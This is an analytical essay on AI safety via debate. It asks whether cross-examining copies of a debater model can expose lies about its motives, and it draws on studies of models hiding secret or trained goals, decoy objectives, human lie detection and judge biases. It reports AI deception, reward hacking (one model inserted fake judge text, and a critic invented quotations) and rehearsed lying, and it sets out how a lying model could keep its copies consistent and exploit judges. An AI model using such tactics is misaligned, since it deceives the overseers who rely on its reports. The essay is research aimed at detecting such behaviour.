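Alice's account of what caused this particular recommendation deserves the least weight. The Qwen3 models show that a model can choose well while being badly wrong about its own preferences, and the judge can't tell from Alice's good advice whether the same is true of her. Current evidence doesn't justify accepting such an account on her word alone, or treating a contradiction in it as proof that she lied. Experiments that question models about objectives researchers planted in them are a closer test, because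 those models may have a reason to hide the objectives.

Still, contradictions about motives are some evidence of lying if liars contradict themselves more often than honest models do. The strength of that evidence depends on the two rates. Capable models are also becoming more coherent, so it may become less plausible to excuse Alice's contradictions by saying that she has no settled motives to report.

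The excuse also undermines Alice's own statement. She told the firm that price was her *only* reason. If she had no settled reason, or couldn't tell what her reason was, she wasn't justified in saying that, even if she believed it. The judge could therefore reject her statement without finding that she lied.

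## What it takes to keep answers consistent

On both the hopeful and the sceptical view, Alice's copies could all tell the same false story. The views differ on how much work that takes. If a lie is much harder to keep consistent than the truth, training will push debaters towards honesty, and most of the contradictions Bob finds will come from liars. If both take about the same work to keep consistent, the judge can learn very little from a consistent account.

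The honest player in the iceberg debate has an advantage because true statements about the iceberg all agree with one another. An honest Alice has this advantage only for things she settled when she chose service A. If Bob asks about anything else, she has to work out an answer on the spot, as a liar would. So an honest debater's advantage over a liar depends on how each keeps its answers consistent and on what Bob asks.

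### Settling the account early

The 2019 rules let Bob go back only to things Alice has written in the debate. If she decides on her account before her first statement, and the operator keeps her private reasoning, every copy Bob can question will have that account.

An honest Alice needs little extra work to keep her answers consistent. She compares the prices in her notes because she needs to choose a service, and each copy can then read the comparison. A dishonest Alice has to make her real decision and also invent a false account of it before she knows what Bob will ask. If she writes the false account down, anyone who later reads her notes will find a plan to deceive, which would be far stronger evidence of dishonesty than a contradiction. If she doesn't, each copy has to reconstruct the account for itself.

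Bob should therefore ask about details that a real decision would have settled and a false account might leave out, such as which service Alice looked at first or what nearly changed her mind. But honest debaters can also give inconsistent answers to obscure questions. A commenter on the writeup by Barnes and colleagues proposed that a player should lose if the player and an absent teammate gave different answers to a yes-or-no question. The commenter also noted that an opponent could ask something so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that an honest pair would probably disagree. If Alice never considered a seven-year contract, for example, her copies might disagree about whether she would have chosen A on one.

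### Following one simple rule

A liar doesn't need to prepare every detail if she answers each question the way an adviser who cared only about price would. This rule fits in one line, and any copy of the debater can apply it to questions nobody foresaw.

If price really was Alice's only reason, she gives the same answers by telling the truth. But an honest adviser with mixed reasons may find it harder to be consistent than the liar does, because the truth can be more complicated than the lie. This is a serious problem for the hopeful view. Suppose Alice prefers A partly for its price and partly because it seems more reliable, and would pay somewhere between $1,000 and $3,000 for the extra reliability. Bob asks what she would recommend if B cost $2,000 less than A. Her copies have to weigh price against reliability, and some may say A while others say B, whereas the liar's copies all say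 B.

The rule determines which service a copy should choose, but not what Alice did while she was choosing. If Bob asks what she read first, the copies can infer from the rule what a price-minded adviser would have read, presumably the price lists, and they will probably all agree. That answer is safe unless the operator has a log that disproves it.

Bob can also push the rule to an extreme by asking a copy of Alice whether she would still recommend A if it were a dollar cheaper than B but lost the firm's records every month. If the copy says yes, it looks like a terrible adviser, and if it says no, it has admitted that price isn't all that matters. But an honest Alice would have to admit this too, and would explain that she had meant price was the only important difference between two good services. The question is therefore better for clarifying her claim than for exposing a lie.

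### Saying little

A copy that says less gives Bob less to examine. Each of Alice's copies could reply that A was cheaper and refuse to elaborate, or reply that it cannot know its own motives. The second reply may well be true, since some models describe their own preferences badly.

Barnes and colleagues respond to evasion by not letting a debater rely later on a claim it won't commit to. So if Alice's copies say they can't know her motives, she has to give up the claim that "cost was my only reason".

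How much this hurts her depends on what the debate is about. If the firm asked which service to use, the evasion barely hurts her, because she can drop the claim about her motives and still argue that A is cheaper, which the judge can check. If the firm asked why she recommended A, she loses her main claim, but so would an honest Alice who gave the same answer because it was true. Bob hasn't proved his own claim either, since a copy that says it cannot know its motives hasn't admitted to wanting access.

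Bob can test a copy's claim that it doesn't know its motives by asking about two motives in the same words. The copy might say it can't tell whether access influenced its advice but is sure that price did. An honest copy may have a good reason for the difference, such as a price comparison in its notes, but a copy that only pretends not to know would need such a reason for each motive it wanted to avoid discussing.

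### Guessing what the live debater will say

In another comment on the writeup, Stuart Armstrong pointed out a weakness in the version with human teams, in which an absent teammate says what a disputed statement meant. If the teammate could predict how the debate would continue, they could give whichever meaning their partner would need. An earlier copy of Alice might do the same for the live Alice. An honest copy doesn't need to predict anything if it and the live debater are reporting the same fact.

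Prediction is of little use to the liar in the iceberg debate unless the honest player chooses which step to attack before hearing the copy's answer. Armstrong proposed questioning the live debater instead of an earlier copy. The questioner would ask as soon as an ambiguity seemed suspicious and, if the answer blocked one line of attack, would start again on another. He thought this would be more secure but take longer.

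A dishonest copy needs to predict very little to keep its answers about motives consistent. If Alice wants to hide an interest in access, "access played no part" is the convenient answer whatever Bob does next. Questioning an earlier copy is useful because it doesn't know what happened later, but a copy lying about its motives seldom needs to know. This is probably the biggest weakness of cross-examination about motives.

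Bob can regain some of the advantage by producing a fact that makes Alice's stated reason count against her recommendation. Suppose he shows in the third round that she missed a discount, and that B would cost $35,000 over three years, compared with $36,000 for A. If price was her only reason, she should now recommend B. An honest Alice can say that she got the price wrong and change her advice without contradicting anything her earlier copies said.

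A dishonest Alice who still wants access must either give up A or find another reason for it. If she says that reliability mattered from the start, Bob can question copies from before the discount came up, and they will probably say that only price mattered. She might sincerely have misremembered, as people sometimes do after defending a position. Still, the surprise of the discount creates a problem for a liar that an honest debater doesn't face, unless the liar foresaw it or claimed less at the beginning.

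### A player who never chooses a word

A debater can also plan to have no fixed answer. In the word-guessing game from the comments on the writeup by Barnes and colleagues, a player can do this by never choosing a word and answering each question in whichever way leaves the most words possible. This works as long as some word fits all the answers so far.

Suppose the only possible words are "trout", "eagle" and "bat". The guesser asks whether the word is a fish, and the player says no, because "no" leaves two words and "yes" would leave one. The guesser then asks whether it is a bird. Either answer leaves one word, so the player might say no again. Only "bat" now remains, and the player can name it without contradicting either answer.

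If the guesser instead asks three separate copies one question each, the first denies that the word is a fish, the second that it is a bird and the third that it is a mammal, because each denial leaves two of the three words possible. The three answers can't all be true. The player's rule keeps answers consistent within a single conversation but not across copies. This is an advantage of questioning copies, although Bob has no complete list of motives to ask about.

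Open questions may work better against a debater that hasn't settled on a story. If Bob asks each copy what else counted in A's favour, one may say reliability and another customer support. These answers don't strictly conflict, since both could have counted, but Bob can then ask each copy about the other's reason.

The commenters also discussed a cruder trick. If a mismatch between two yes-or-no answers loses the debate, both respondents can say yes to everything. One commenter suggested reversing the question at random, so that one respondent is asked "is it a dog?" and the other "is it not a dog?". Bob could similarly ask some copies whether access influenced the advice and others whether the advice was free of that influence. This would catch a copy that says no to everything, but not one that understands both questions and denies the influence each time.

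### Errors that nobody is defending

Experiments in which one party questions another give some idea of how hard it is to keep answers consistent. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), one language model, the examiner, questioned another about a factual claim and then decided whether the claim was true. In the paper's example, the claim was that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, the other model answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

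The cross-examination experiments tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and LLaMA-7B, all now very old models, on 1,000 questions from each of four sets. The examiner asked six or seven questions on average. With a majority vote over three examinations, it caught more than 70% of the false claims, and roughly 80% or more of the claims it rejected were false. Without follow-up questions, the share of GPT-3's errors that the examiner caught fell by 6% to 10%. On one set, asking GPT-3 if it was sure of its answer caught 18% of its false claims, while cross-examination caught 78%.

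This is good evidence that false statements tend to conflict when nobody is trying to keep them consistent. The model under questioning had no reason to defend its claim, and it had often learned the right answer. But in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the model had given at least one more false answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest that such a model may have learned many false facts that agree with one another. If unplanned errors can be consistent, a planned false account of Alice's motives presumably could be too.

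### Models with a secret in their instructions

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, questioned GPT-4.1 after giving it an ordinary task and a secret objective that they told it not to reveal. In one task, much like Alice's, the model arranged travel for conference visitors and had to book only American Airlines flights, although these cost far more. In another, it acted as a tutor and had to get a user's email address.

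The researchers ran each of the four tasks 20 times with the secret objective and 20 without it. They then asked the model each question ten times per run, which is much like questioning ten copies of Alice restored to the same point.

The ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective. Its F1 score was therefore 0, on a scale where 1 would mean that its admissions identified every run with a secret and no others. Repeating the question would never have produced a contradiction. This strongly supports the sceptical view, because the model seems to have had no difficulty keeping up a flat denial. The secret was easy to keep, though, because every run's instructions included both the objective and the order to hide it.

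Li and colleagues next trained the model on 770 short examples. In half of them, the model answered a factual question wrongly and then admitted the mistake when asked. None of the examples mentioned secret objectives, yet the trained model's F1 score on the secret tasks rose to 0.98. It falsely confessed in no more than 1% of cases.

The researchers divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least half of the ten interrogations. They recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and none from the untrained model. Questioning worked best when it began with a multiple-choice question and gradually became more open. When they dropped the first question and asked openly what the secret objective was, the model more often denied having one or refused to answer.

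The researchers then gave the model a decoy, a harmless second objective that it could cite if it let slip that it had one. In three of the four tasks, the trained model revealed as much as before and cited the decoy in only 10% to 32% of interrogations. But when it answered questions about runs that the ordinary GPT-4.1 had carried out, it no longer reliably avoided citing the decoy.

The decoy had a larger effect on Claude Sonnet 4, which had not received this training. The researchers wrote the opening words of its answer, "My secret objective is", and had it finish the sentence. It revealed every detail without a decoy, but with one, the share of details it revealed fell by 40% to 48% in three of the four tasks, and it mentioned the decoy in at least 97% of interrogations. It often gave the decoy first, added invented details, and told the truth only in its last answer. A ready-made account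 can apparently hide a secret for a few questions and then fail. The 2019 rules would let Bob keep questioning in this way, because he can ask a copy about an answer from an earlier cross-examination.

The honesty training made the model more willing to confess but didn't make lies harder to keep consistent. A debater rewarded for winning would have an incentive not to confess. Li and colleagues warn that an instruction to keep a secret may be a fairly weak incentive to lie, and that results might differ for objectives learned in training.

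### Models trained to deny a goal

The models in *Telling FIBS* learned their goals in training. The one that promoted Bird Labs denied having that goal whether or not the denial was true, so questioning more copies would probably have produced only more denials.

But the denials weren't equally firm. Hollinsworth and colleagues followed each denial with "Did you respond truthfully?" and scored how likely the model was to admit lying compared with standing by its answer. In each of eight models, they compared lies about the model's own goal with honest denials of goals it didn't have. For the median model, a randomly chosen lie scored higher than a randomly chosen honest denial 91% of the time, where chance is 50%. One of their most complex probes, which read the model's activations, did no better at telling the two apart.

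A lying copy can have a higher probability of confessing than an honest one, even if neither ever confesses. Bob would struggle to detect this by asking questions. If a lying copy would confess once in 1,000 times and an honest copy once in 10,000, he would need thousands of answers to tell them apart. The operator can read the probabilities from a single copy, but the judge would have to trust that reading and would need honest denials from the same model to compare it with. Training might also teach a debater to deny more firmly.

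The model trained to do badly at mathematics was the main exception. The probe separated the model's lies from its honest denials only 63% of the time, but this rose to 93% when the model could see an example of itself underperforming. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that without the example, the model didn't necessarily believe it had the goal. If so, some of its denials may have been consistent because they were sincere. A copy of Alice should therefore be able to see her advice when Bob questions the copy.

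Another of their experiments came closer to asking a model for its reasons. They chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way all ten times, then pushed it towards a different answer with a hint from a supposed answer key. They then asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key. In all but the smallest Qwen3.5 model, the probe almost perfectly separated answers that had followed the key from those that hadn't, and so did how strongly the model leaned towards admitting that it would have answered differently.

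This is encouraging for questions about what a debater would have done in a different case. But a model could do well just by recognising that its answer was wrong, without knowing what led it to that answer. If A is the better service, Alice's advice contains no such error for a copy to notice.

### People with a cover story

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Granhag and colleagues report that people classify only about 54% of truths and lies correctly, and discuss questions that might raise that rate. They argue that lying usually takes more effort than telling the truth, because a liar has to invent a story, remember what they told to whom, suppress the truth and watch the listener for signs of disbelief. An earlier copy of Alice avoids some of this work because it can reread everything it has said and can't see the judge's face, but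 it still has to invent answers that fit together.

Sooniste, Granhag and colleagues (2013), in *True and false intentions*, gave 70 students in Gothenburg ten minutes to plan a trip to a shopping mall. Half planned to buy two gifts. The others planned to leave a memory stick of illegal material in a shop, and prepared a cover story about shopping. Before the students set off, the researchers stopped them and asked what they intended to do, then how they had planned it.

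| Main question | Average words from truth-tellers | Average words from liars |
|---|---|---|
| What do you intend to do? | 99 | 113 |
| How did you plan it? | 116 | 65 |

Both liars and truth-tellers expected the questions about planning less than the questions about their intentions. The liars gave shorter, vaguer and less detailed answers to the main planning question, because they had no memory of actually planning a shopping trip. Their answers about their intentions were less specific than the truth-tellers' but just as long and detailed.

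This supports asking Alice both what she decided and how she decided it. But the researchers measured length and detail, not contradictions. The 2019 rules limit a copy's answer to 200 characters, or about 35 words, so most of this difference would not show.

Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer (2019), in *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, got a less hopeful result. They interviewed 77 students. The liars planned to install a virus on a university computer, and the truth-tellers planned to install a presentation program called SlideDog. The study found no difference between the two groups' answers in detail or plausibility, even for questions about planning. This may be because the liars had received the same information about SlideDog for their cover story. When asked about the outline of the presentation, they could make one up. Bogaard and colleagues describe the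 earlier findings on false intentions as mixed.

People who prepare a lie can stick to it. In *Discriminating Between Statements of True and False Intent*, Granhag, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2016) interviewed 60 people three times each about what they meant to do. They counted what each person repeated, left out and added from one interview to the next. Liars and truth-tellers were very similar on all three measures, and the researchers called consistency "a pernicious cue to deceit".

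### Liars in separate rooms

Comparing two people's answers works better than comparing one person's answers over time. In an experiment that Vrij and colleagues describe, some pairs of people had lunch together at a restaurant and others only pretended to. All the pairs had a chance to prepare, and interviewers then questioned each person alone.

How well a pair's answers agreed on expected questions, such as what they did in the restaurant, predicted whether the pair was lying or truthful no better than chance. The interviewers also asked where the nearest diners had sat and had each person sketch the restaurant. Lying pairs' answers to these unexpected tasks were less alike than truthful pairs' answers, so agreement on them classified up to 80% of the pairs correctly.

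The same pattern appears when people lie about what they are going to do. In *Discriminating between true and false intent among small cells of suspects*, Sooniste, Granhag and colleagues (2014) questioned 232 people who had made plans in pairs or groups of four. Liars agreed with their partners about their intentions as much as truth-tellers did, but agreed less about how they had planned them.

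*Detecting False Intent Amongst Small Cells of Suspects* (2015) reports two experiments on groups of three, with 132 and 123 people. Liars agreed with one another less than truth-tellers did on both kinds of question. The second experiment included three interviews with each person, and liars were as consistent with their own earlier statements as truth-tellers were.

These results are some of the best support for the hopeful view. Keeping liars apart makes lying harder, and asking them how they formed a plan seems to make it harder still. Holding back evidence also helps. Vrij and colleagues report that interviewers trained to get a suspect's account before revealing what they knew classified 85% of cases correctly, compared with 56% for untrained interviewers. Bob might likewise question Alice's copies before he mentions a log.

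### How close these tests come

*Spilling the Beans* is the experiment most like questioning earlier copies, because it ran ten separate interrogations of each finished run. But the model had seen its whole task, and there was no later debate that the copies didn't know about. Among the human studies, the restaurant experiment is the closest, because neither liar could hear the other. Interviewing one person repeatedly is more like questioning the live Alice again. So is *LM vs LM*, because the model being questioned could see its earlier answers.

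Two copies of Alice are also more likely than two people to invent the same details, because they have the same habits. Suppose Bob asks two respondents ten yes-or-no questions that their false account doesn't settle. If they answer at random, they have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of agreeing on all ten. If both favor the same answer to each question and give it nine times out of ten, the chance rises to about 14%. The 80% success rate with pairs of people is therefore probably too optimistic for copies of a model.

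The most important gap in this evidence is that none of these liars had trained against the questioning. The students in Gothenburg had ten minutes to prepare. GPT-4.1 lost nothing if its answers conflicted. The models in *Telling FIBS* had learned to deny a goal but had not learned to defend an account against an opponent looking for contradictions. A debater trained with cross-examination would face such questions repeatedly and would lose whenever Bob exposed a damaging conflict in its answers.

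Training only has to make Alice's copies answer new questions in the same way, and a simple rule might be enough for that. It doesn't have to prepare her for each question, so what Vrij and colleagues suggest about liars may not apply to her. They suggest that liars shouldn't be able to counter unexpected questions, because by definition they haven't prepared answers, which is plausible for a person facing a single interview.

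Training would help an honest Alice too, by rewarding her for keeping clear notes and saying when she doesn't know something. But if her real reasons were mixed and her copies kept losing debates over small differences in how they described those reasons, she might learn to say that only price mattered.

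## What a judge may conclude from a contradiction

How much a contradiction should change the judge's opinion depends on how often honest and dishonest debaters contradict themselves. Nobody seems to have measured either rate for debaters questioned about their own motives, so the rates below are illustrative. Suppose an honest debater's copies contradict each other on 5% of questions and a dishonest debater's on 20%. Suppose that, before any questioning, the judge thinks Alice is equally likely to be lying or telling the truth about her reason.

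### One question chosen in advance

Bob commits to one question, puts it to two of Alice's copies, and gets conflicting answers. This would happen 5 times in 100 debates with an honest Alice and 20 times in 100 with a dishonest one. Of those 25 contradictions, 20 come from a liar, so the probability that Alice is lying rises from 50% to 80%:

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.80

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If only one adviser in ten lies about its reasons, 1,000 debates would produce 20 contradictions from the 100 liars and 45 from the 900 honest advisers, so the probability that Alice is lying would be only 31%. But if the odds start even and honest copies contradict each other on just one question in 1,000, the probability rises to 99.5%. The hopeful view in effect assumes a rate about that low, which is plausible for questions about icebergs but much less so for questions about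 motives.

### The worst of ten answers

Suppose Bob tries ten different questions, rather than repeating one as the 2019 rules allow, and shows the judge only the worst result.

An honest Alice gets through one question without a contradiction 95% of the time, and through all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Bob therefore has something to show in 40% of debates against her. A dishonest Alice gets through all ten with probability 0.80¹⁰, or about 11%, so he has something to show in 89% of debates. The probability that she is lying, given that he shows a contradiction, is

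0.89 / (0.89 + 0.40) = 0.69

The quoted exchange is genuine and could be word for word the same as before, but it is weaker evidence because Bob had ten chances to find it. With 100 questions, he would find a contradiction in more than 99% of debates against an honest Alice, so showing one would leave the judge's probability at about the 50% they started with.

Selection does much less harm when honest debaters almost never contradict themselves. If an honest Alice contradicted herself once per 1,000 questions, ten attempts would produce a contradiction only 1% of the time, and the probability that she was lying, given a contradiction, would still be 99%. This may be why Barnes and colleagues could allow cherry-picking in debates about physics.

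A judge who doesn't know how many questions Bob asked can't make this correction. Telling Bob to quote fairly probably wouldn't help. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to argue as strongly as possible against every solution. After training that rewarded them for winning, both groups behaved in the same adversarial way. It would be safer for the operator to log every question and add a line such as "ten questions, one contradiction" to the transcript.

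### When the judge sees all ten

With the full record, the judge can count consistent answers as well as contradictions. Each contradiction multiplies the odds that Alice is lying by 0.20/0.05, or 4. Each consistent answer multiplies them by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. With k contradictions in ten questions, the odds are

4ᵏ × 0.84¹⁰⁻ᵏ

Three contradictions give odds of 64 × 0.30, or about 19 to 1, which is a probability of 95%. With no contradictions, the odds are 0.18 to 1, or 15%.

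| Contradictions in ten questions | Chance if Alice is honest | Chance if Alice is lying | Probability that she is lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 11% | 15% |
| 1 | 32% | 27% | 46% |
| 2 | 7% | 30% | 80% |
| 3 | 1% | 20% | 95% |

A single contradiction in ten answers slightly favours Alice, because a liar would produce two on average. So the same quoted exchange could justify an 80%, 69% or 46% probability that Alice is lying, depending on how Bob found it and what the judge knows about the other nine answers.

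The full record also won't settle most cases. A dishonest Alice produces three or more contradictions in only about a third of debates.

### When the answers are not independent

These calculations assume that, for a given kind of debater, a contradiction on one question doesn't make a contradiction on the next more likely. That could easily be false. If all ten of Bob's questions use the word "access" and the copies understand it differently, he may get several contradictions from one misunderstanding. In the extreme case where all ten questions always give the same result, ten contradictions are no stronger evidence than one, and the probability is 80%. Ten consistent answers would lower it only to 46%.

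Honest debaters may also differ from one another. Suppose nine in ten honest advisers never contradict themselves, while the tenth has mixed reasons and contradicts itself on half of all questions. The average is still 5%. If Bob finds five contradictions in ten questions, the calculation that assumes independence gives a 99.8% probability that Alice is lying. But an honest adviser with mixed reasons contradicts itself five times in ten quite often, and allowing for such advisers lowers the probability to 52%.

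A similar problem affects a record without contradictions. Suppose half of all liars have prepared so well that they never contradict themselves, and the other half contradict themselves on 40% of questions, so the average rate among liars is still 20%. After ten consistent answers, the chance that Alice is lying is then 46% instead of 15%. A judge who suspects that liars prepare should give a consistent account very little credit.

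Bob can reduce the dependence by asking about unrelated things, such as what Alice read, what she would choose at another price, and which drawbacks of service A she considered. The judge can also treat contradictions with an obvious common cause as one. Neither precaution helps against a liar who has prepared the whole account well.

### Two rules for judging

Even if the judge is confident that Alice lied, it isn't obvious who should win. Barnes and colleagues assume that one debater is perfectly honest, and under their rules a debater loses if there is compelling evidence that they lied. We can call this the forfeit rule. They prefer it because looking for a lie can be much easier than comparing the overall strength of two cases.

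Under a weighing rule, the judge votes for whichever side is more likely to be right, given all the evidence. Catching Alice in a lie is then often weak evidence for Bob. If both debaters lie a lot, as they may early in training, catching one of them lying is little help in judging whose answer is better. Alice may also have lied about something that has no bearing on whether her answer is right.

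The better rule depends on what the debate is about. Suppose the firm asked which service to use, and the two are equally good apart from price. If Alice lied about her motives, A would still cost $2,000 less on the price lists. Under the forfeit rule, the firm would choose B and pay more. The weighing rule is better here, although the lie would be a good reason to check Alice's other claims.

If the debate is about whether cost was Alice's only reason, proof that she lied about this settles the debate, so weighing the evidence and applying the forfeit rule lead to the same verdict. The verdicts can differ if she was sincerely mistaken. A judge weighing the evidence should still vote against her statement because it is false, but the forfeit rule would not apply because she did not lie.

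The forfeit rule is least suitable when Bob claims to know Alice's real reason. Suppose he claims that she is hiding an interest in access. If a contradiction leads the judge to put the probability that she is lying at 80%, and half of all advisers who lie about their reasons are hiding such an interest, then the probability that Bob is right is 0.80 × 0.5, or 40%. A judge weighing the evidence should therefore reject his claim, but under the forfeit rule he still wins.

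Under the forfeit rule, the judge can also accept anything both debaters agree on, provided one of them is perfectly honest. This works well for physics, where both know the subject, but it can fail for motives. Alice and Bob might agree that price played some part in her decision because it sounds plausible, when neither of them knows.

Bob should therefore have to argue separately that Alice's stated reason is false and that she wanted access. If the evidence of a lie is strong enough, the judge could apply the forfeit rule to the claim about her stated reason, but should weigh the evidence for the claim about access.

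### What debaters would learn

In training, judges' mistakes matter less than which kind of debater wins more often. Suppose Bob shows the judges the worst of ten answers, and they treat any contradiction in it as proof of a lie. An honest Alice then loses 40% of her debates and an ordinary liar loses 89%, so training still favours honesty over careless lying.

A rehearsed liar does better than either. If its copies contradict each other on 1% of questions, Bob catches it in only 10% of debates. Suppose an honest debater faces this liar, each questions the other's copies, and a coin flip decides the debate when both or neither have contradicted themselves. The honest debater wins only about 35% of the time, well below the 50% at which honesty does as well as lying, so training would push debaters towards rehearsed accounts.

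Judges could be more lenient by checking all ten answers and penalizing Alice only for two or more contradictions. An honest Alice would then lose 9% of debates, an ordinary liar 62%, and a rehearsed liar less than 1%. The rehearsed liar would still lose less often than an honest Alice, but the gap would be much smaller.

Strict punishment also encourages vagueness, because every specific answer risks a contradiction. If an honest Alice answers three of ten questions specifically and says of the other seven only that she weighed several factors, her chance of being caught in a contradiction falls from 40% to 14%. Judges can discourage this by refusing to let her rely on anything her copies wouldn't commit to, as Barnes and colleagues propose.

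When the judge weighs the evidence, Alice benefits from being vague if the judge already trusts her because she has usually been honest. Saying more would mostly give Bob more to attack. If the judge distrusts her, she has to offer details that the judge can check. Rehearsal also helps her with this kind of judge, but less if the judge knows that some liars rehearse.

The weighing rule penalizes an honest debater less for qualifying its account. Alice can admit that price mattered most but reliability counted a little, and the judge can treat this as a correction instead of an automatic defeat. She still has to give up the word "only", so she needs some reward for the admission. A commenter on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* said that conceding makes little sense in current protocols without a reward. The Google DeepMind experiment supports this. Its critics often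 conceded early in training but rarely later. In preliminary runs, allowing draws gave results no better than training without a critic.

In the same experiment, the judge voted eight times on each solution, and a debater with six votes received 0.75 instead of a full win. A graded reward like this could address the worry of Barnes and colleagues that judges who credit only complete honesty give debaters no reason to lie a little less. If Alice's reward were the judge's probability that she was honest, she would receive 0.54 for one contradiction in ten and 0.05 for three. This would reward her for reducing her contradictions, whether she did so by being more honest or by rehearsing more.

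### Copies that must agree and surprise

Training might not settle on any strategy, because cross-examination gives a debater conflicting aims. It must agree with its copies but surprise its opponent, which is also a copy. The rock-paper-scissors game that Barnes and colleagues describe, in which teammates must play the same move without planning in secret, shows why there may be no equilibrium.

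Suppose a round is a draw when both teams fail to match. If everyone picks at random, teammates match only a third of the time. A team that always plays rock wins 78% of rounds against random opponents, mostly because those opponents rarely match. But it always loses to a team that always plays paper, which loses to one that always plays scissors, which loses to one that always plays rock. Against any opponents, a team does best by sticking to one move, but every move loses to another, so the game has no equilibrium.

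Game theorists have found the same problem in games where a player forgets its own choices. *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (Wichardt, 2008) gives an example with no equilibrium. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns a variation of it into a penalty shoot-out. The shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the earlier choice, and can score only if the two choices match. A shooter who always picks left is predictable, but one who chooses at random each time will often pick two different sides.

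The shoot-out does have an equilibrium if the shooter can make both choices together, half the time picking left twice and half the time picking right twice. Tewolde and colleagues set this solution aside because it amounts to memory. Alice's private notes could provide that memory. She could pick one of several false accounts at random, write it down, and let every copy read it. Her copies would then agree, and Bob couldn't predict their answers unless he knew everything she knew, as Barnes and colleagues assume he does.

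When the dispute is about motives, Alice has little need to be unpredictable. Bob gains nothing from predicting that she will say "only price" if her account, unlike the iceberg argument, has no false step for him to attack. Training might then be stable after all, but the stable strategy would be rehearsed lying.

An unstable game could make debaters cycle through strategies during training. The Google DeepMind researchers looked for this by matching each debater against versions of its opponent from slightly earlier and later in training, and saw no clear cycling. This is reassuring about ordinary debate, but it isn't much evidence about cross-examination, because their debaters didn't have to agree with copies of themselves.

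### Whether real judges could follow these rules

None of the 2026 experiments on debate training and judges used cross-examination, but they do show how well judges cope with a determined critic.

The Google DeepMind result is encouraging overall. The researchers trained a model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, partly by inserting text made to look as if it came from the judge. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

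These benefits depended on limiting how much the critic could write. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. The researchers think training debaters will usually teach them to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic then routinely made up quotations and falsely claimed that its opponent had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Under the 2019 rules for cross-examination, Bob can't invent an answer because the system copies the exchange into the transcript. He can still call a harmless difference a blatant contradiction, and a judge this weak probably couldn't tell that he was wrong.

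Letting the other side rebut the critic's objections made the model trained by the weakened judge more accurate, almost matching one trained by the normal judge without a rebuttal. Alice should likewise get a chance to explain a contradiction, so Bob shouldn't be able to wait until his last turn to raise it. A commenter on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* describes a possible safeguard, which is to let a debater give up a little of its reward in exchange for another round.

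Bob also has to understand the evidence better than the judge does. According to the Google DeepMind paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the question is about motives, Bob would presumably need to be better than the judge at telling a lying copy from a confused one. Otherwise, he can't help the judge interpret the contradictions he finds.

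Human judges have different weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people debates about detective stories in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or fallacious reasoning. The manipulative style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only manipulations that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt might have a smaller effect, although a debater trained to win might have a larger one.

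People may also misjudge how confident to be. Carro and colleagues asked human judges to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after reading a debate. Verdicts given with confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts. More confident verdicts were therefore more often right, but the judges were still overconfident, and a judge like that might well treat a 69% chance of lying as near certainty. The operator can calculate the probability for them if it has realistic rates to use.

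A judge's starting beliefs can also distort the verdict. Carro and colleagues gave the model Claude Sonnet 4 either a true or a false belief about each topic before it judged. Debate raised its accuracy from 91% to 93% when the belief was true, and lowered it from 13% to 8% when the belief was false. With a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%. A judge like Claude Sonnet 4 that already distrusted Alice might take one contradiction as confirmation, despite nine consistent answers. Pooling verdicts could help when the judges are people. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it, the best result of any method they tried with human judges.
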